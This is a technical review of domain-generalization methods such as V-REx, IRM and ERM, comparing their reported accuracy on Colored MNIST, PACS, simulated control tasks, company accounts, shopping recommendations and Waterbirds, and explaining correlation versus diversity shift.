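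Bai and colleagues tested this on ColoredMNIST-INV, a version of Colored MNIST with such pairs. GRIT raised the mean accuracy under distribution shift for all eight training objectives they tried, including ERM and group DRO. In every case it also did better than penalizing differences between the predictions for the two members of a pair. They used validation data to choose the number of removed directions and the other settings. Because the pairs directly indicate what to ignore, these results don't show how well REx or IRM infers it from domain labels alone. The results do suggest that a little direct information about the misleading feature can help whatever the objective.

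Wang, He and Cui, whose theory of weak features appeared earlier, also ran experiments on MNIST with a marker in the corner of the image as the shortcut. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. In one setting, V-REx had an AUC of 0.545 under distribution shift, compared with 0.217 for ERM and 0.5 for random guessing. V-REx largely stopped the marker from misleading the network, but the network still did barely better than chance.

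### Which differences between V-REx and IRM survive?

Neither method is consistently more accurate across these comparisons. V-REx was ahead by 1.8 points in the first comparison and by 1.3 in Chen and colleagues' runs. In DomainBed, when models were selected on the test domain, IRM was ahead by 3.3 points on the −90% environment, but the standard error of that difference is about 5 points. In the label-noise experiments, V-REx led by 5.7 points at 15% noise and IRMv1 led by 15.4 at 25%, but neither lead reaches twice its standard error.

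Repeating an experiment can change accuracy more than switching the penalty does. The 2020 version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* reports 65.2% accuracy for IRM on the −90% environment, with models selected on the test domain. The 2021 version reports 58.5% under the same selection rule. This 6.7-point drop is twice the gap between IRM and V-REx in the 2021 version.

V-REx's results may vary less from run to run than IRMv1's. Its spread was smaller in the first comparison and at all five noise levels in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, where the standard errors at 25% noise were 2.0 for V-REx and 9.1 for IRMv1. But in DomainBed, V-REx had a slightly larger standard error on the −90% environment.

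The largest reported difference between REx and IRM is on the variants with covariate shift, where only REx ever beat chance under strong imbalance. DomainBed and the label-noise experiments don't include those variants, so they provide no evidence for or against that result.

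## Do the findings carry over to other tasks?

On standard collections of natural images, V-REx and IRM have scored about the same as ERM. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* compared the three methods on VLCS and PACS, the collections that Xie and colleagues used, and on OfficeHome, which has 65 kinds of object in art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. It used each source or style in turn as the test domain and selected networks by training-domain validation. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

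| | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 67.5 ± 0.5 |
| IRM | 78.1 ± 0.0 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 66.6 ± 1.0 |
| V-REx | 77.9 ± 0.5 | 85.8 ± 0.6 | 66.7 ± 0.5 |

The largest gap on any dataset is 1.4 points, between V-REx and IRM on PACS, where IRM's score alone has an uncertainty of 1.1 points.

An earlier experiment in the same paper tested the methods on PACS with settings chosen on VLCS, using ten runs per domain. REx averaged 71.1%, IRM 70.9% and ERM 70.6%. The penalty weight chosen on VLCS was only 0.1. If three training domains had risks of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, a V-REx penalty with that weight would add less than 0.02 to a total risk of 3, so the methods were bound to perform similarly.

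Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, tested 16 methods on PACS, OfficeHome, a set of wildlife photographs from several locations and a set of tissue scans from several hospitals. ERM averaged 70.5%, IRM 70.3% and V-REx 70.0%, and the best method reached only 71.1%. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), a benchmark study of models that combine several kinds of input, still starts from DomainBed's finding that carefully tuned ERM matches or beats the specialised methods.

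### Why a new style differs from a reversed colour

Ye and colleagues suggest that these datasets contain a different kind of shift from Colored MNIST. In a *correlation shift*, a feature occurs in both the training and the test data, but its link to the label changes. In a *diversity shift*, some features occur in only one of the two, as when a network trained on photographs meets its first sketch. If p is the training distribution, q the test distribution and z a value of the features that don't determine the label, the two measures are

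diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values that occur in only one distribution

correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|, over values that occur in both

Diversity shift and correlation shift both range from 0 to 1. In Colored MNIST, half the digits are red in training and at test, but a red digit has the label 1 with probability 0.85 in the pooled training data and 0.1 at test. The correlation shift for colour is therefore 0.75, and the diversity shift is 0. If every test image had a style that never occurred in training, the diversity shift for style would be 1 and the correlation shift would be 0.

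For real images, z is unknown, so Ye and colleagues train a network to distinguish training images from test images and estimate both quantities from its features. They found that most existing datasets have mainly one kind of shift. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) puts PACS and VLCS in the diversity group too, but defines that group more loosely, as datasets in which the frequency of spurious features changes.

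Under a diversity shift, the training domains show little of the variation that the penalties rely on. In PACS, for example, the training domains might be paintings, cartoons and photographs, and the test domain sketches. An image's style is a good guide to its domain but a poor one to whether it shows a dog or a guitar, so the training data contain no shortcut like colour, whose reliability varies across the training domains. IRM's constraint also rules out very little, because the domain can be identified from the style.

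REx prepares a model for more extreme versions of the differences between training domains. It might seem better suited to this case because a new style changes the distribution of inputs, but no weighted sum of paintings, cartoons and photographs contains a sketch, even with negative weights. If cartoons are easier than paintings, V-REx will push their risks together, and there is no particular reason why this should help with sketches.

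ERM also fails less badly on these datasets. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim found that none of the existing methods they tested collapsed on PACS, unlike on Colored MNIST. Their own models had a risk of about 0.03 when photographs were the test domain and between 0.15 and 0.30 when sketches were. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) held out the photographs in PACS and fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Because of that pretraining, the choice of training objective hardly mattered, and ERM scored 95.1% and IRM 95.2%.

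### Simulated robots with a copied reading

REx did better than both IRM and ERM on control tasks that the REx paper adapted from the DeepMind Control Suite to contain a spurious feature. In these tasks, a program learns to move simulated bodies, such as making a two-legged figure walk. The program received a noisy version of the body's state, plus noise-free copies of one or two state variables, multiplied by 1 in one training domain, by 2 in the other and by 3 at test. During training, it also had to predict its next three rewards from its next three actions. The copies were more useful for this than the noisy readings, but their relation to the reward changed with the multiplier.

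The experimenters tuned the penalty weight and its starting time on a separate task, balancing a pole on a cart, then used the same settings on the walking task and on a task of spinning an object with a finger. REx did better on both, averaged over ten runs. Tuning on a separate task protects against overfitting to the test better than the procedure in the first Colored MNIST comparison did.

The reason REx won is less clear. The paper's explanation is that REx's robustness to covariate shift outweighed its weakness when some domains are noisier than others. IRM would have done better on a simple linear version of the problem. Suppose a model has to predict a state variable with variance 1 from a reading with noise variance 0.25 and from the scaled copy. The table gives the squared-error risk of three rules.

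| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule using only the noisy reading | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ERM | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Best rule with equal training risks | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

The best rule with zero IRMv1 penalty uses only the noisy reading. The best rule with equal risks undershoots at scale 1, overshoots by the same amount at scale 2, and overshoots much further at scale 3. The risk is quadratic in the scale, so a rule that uses the copy can still have equal risks at two scales. A third training scale would prevent this, for the same reason that the REx paper's linear theorem requires three interventions on each input.

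The trained programs were not linear, and a network could in principle work out the scale by comparing the copy with the noisy reading. The penalty weight was also only 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence that REx can help outside Colored MNIST, but weak evidence that equal risks made the programs ignore the copy.

### Company accounts

The appendix of the REx paper reports a test on financial data in which REx and IRM behaved almost identically. The data covered several thousand listed companies from 2014 to 2018, with 37 indicators per company per year. A small network predicted whether a company's value would rise or fall the following year. Each year was a domain. Each task used three years for training, one for deciding when to stop training and one for testing, which gave 20 possible tasks.

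ERM averaged 54.6%, IRM 55.3% and REx 55.5%, and accuracy varied between tasks by about 5 or 6 points. On individual tasks, IRM and REx were sometimes substantially more or less accurate than ERM, but they hardly differed from each other. The penalties evidently changed what the network learned, but on average this didn't improve accuracy significantly. Accuracy was close to guessing, so there may have been little stable signal for a penalty to preserve.

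### Views, baskets and purchases

*RMBRec* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a variance penalty to recommend products on three Chinese shopping sites. It treated each type of customer behaviour as a domain, so viewing an item, adding it to a basket and buying it each had a separate risk. The paper also tested two versions of IRM in place of the penalty. The table gives the percentage of users whose top ten recommendations included an item they later bought.

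| | Taobao | TMall | Beibei |
|---|---|---|---|
| No invariance penalty | 13.21 | 13.60 | 8.71 |
| IRM-V1 | 14.56 | 14.11 | 9.13 |
| IRM-V2 | 13.89 | 13.04 | 9.02 |
| Variance of risks (REx) | 14.62 | 15.49 | 9.24 |

The variance penalty was best on all three sites, but on Taobao and Beibei it beat IRM-V1 by only about 0.1 points. Its lead was 1.4 points on TMall, where IRM-V2 did worse than training with no penalty. Cai and colleagues' IRM-V2 keeps the classifier fixed at 1, like the original IRMv1, whereas their IRM-V1 also trains the classifier.

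The system trained on purchases and then had to predict later purchases, so this comparison doesn't test generalisation to a new domain. The penalty was meant to stop the more plentiful but less reliable views and baskets from distorting the predictions. V-REx helped, although it could have been a poor choice because the behaviours differ in how noisy they are.

On TMall, the choice of domains mattered more than the choice of penalty. The dataset had 1.8 million views but only 1,996 additions to baskets, and almost none of its purchases followed one. Dropping the basket data raised the score from 15.49 to 18.95, a larger gain than any penalty gave. V-REx weights every domain's risk equally in the variance, however few examples the domain has, so a tiny and unrepresentative domain can skew the whole model.

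### Domain labels that hide the problem

In Colored MNIST and the control tasks, the domain labels divide the data so that the misleading feature behaves differently across training domains. Two experiments on the Waterbirds photographs suggest that the findings depend heavily on this division.

Bai and colleagues, whose GRIT method removes unstable directions from a network's features, also tested the penalties without GRIT. They trained simple classifiers on features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, and left CLIP unchanged. The table shows test accuracy for Colored MNIST and worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, in percent, averaged over ten runs.

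| | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST with GRIT | Waterbirds | Waterbirds with GRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.0 | 67.9 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| IRMv1 | 59.9 | 70.3 | 47.8 | 78.8 |
| V-REx | 54.8 | 68.2 | 48.3 | 81.0 |
| Group DRO (four groups) | 30.9 | 68.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 |

Without GRIT, both penalties beat ERM by a wide margin on Colored MNIST but fell 4 to 5 points below it on Waterbirds, probably because the Waterbirds domains used for IRMv1 and V-REx were defined by background. One domain contained only land backgrounds, where 98% of the birds were landbirds, and the other only water backgrounds, where 85% were waterbirds. A classifier that uses only the background, with these percentages as its confidence, has exactly the right confidence in each domain, so its IRMv1 penalty is zero.

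V-REx does penalise that classifier, because the classifier's risks are about 0.08 on land and 0.42 on water. But the classifier could narrow this gap by becoming less confident on land. Group DRO did much better because it again had the four groups defined by bird type and background.

Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) instead varied the proportions of the four groups between domains in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, which is closer to the set-up of Colored MNIST. They trained a large image network and tested IRM but not V-REx. Accuracy in the worst group was 84.4% with IRM and 23.7% with ERM.

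The penalty may not account for all of that gain. IRM drew its training images equally from each domain, while ERM drew them at random from the whole set. Four other methods that sampled the domains equally scored between 84.7% and 85.6%, though they work quite differently from IRM. The network and its training also differed from those of Bai and colleagues, so the difference between 84% and 48% can't be attributed to the domain labels alone.

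Medina and colleagues also used Spawrious, a set of artificial dog images in which the background behind each breed changes between training and test. In an easy version, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 86.2%, compared with 84.1% for ERM. In a hard version with more backgrounds, IRM fell to 35.2% and ERM to 54.9%. Three other methods with equal sampling stayed between 53.7% and 55.4%, which suggests that the IRM penalty caused the drop.

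### Is it enough for the network to know the stable feature?

A penalty can shift a model towards a stable feature only if the model can use that feature. On Colored MNIST, the penalties failed when they became strong before the network had learned to recognise digits. Pretrained features might seem to remove this difficulty.

The results of Bai and colleagues suggest that they remove only part of it. With GRIT, ERM reached 67.9% on Colored MNIST using the same CLIP features, so those features must contain most of what a classifier needs to recognise the digits. Without GRIT, V-REx reached only 54.8% and IRMv1 59.9%, so the penalties did not separate this information from colour as well as GRIT did by directly comparing the same digit in both colours. IRMv1's 5-point lead over V-REx is larger than the variation between runs would explain, and it reverses the order of the first Colored MNIST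 comparison.

On Waterbirds, the penalties did worse than ERM until GRIT removed much of the background information. V-REx then beat ERM by 11 points and IRMv1 beat it by 9. V-REx may have gained because the two domains now differed mainly in their mix of birds. A classifier that favours landbirds, the more common type, has a low risk in the land domain and a high one in the water domain, so equalising the risks gives waterbirds more weight. That would correct an imbalance between the types of bird rather than identify the background as misleading.
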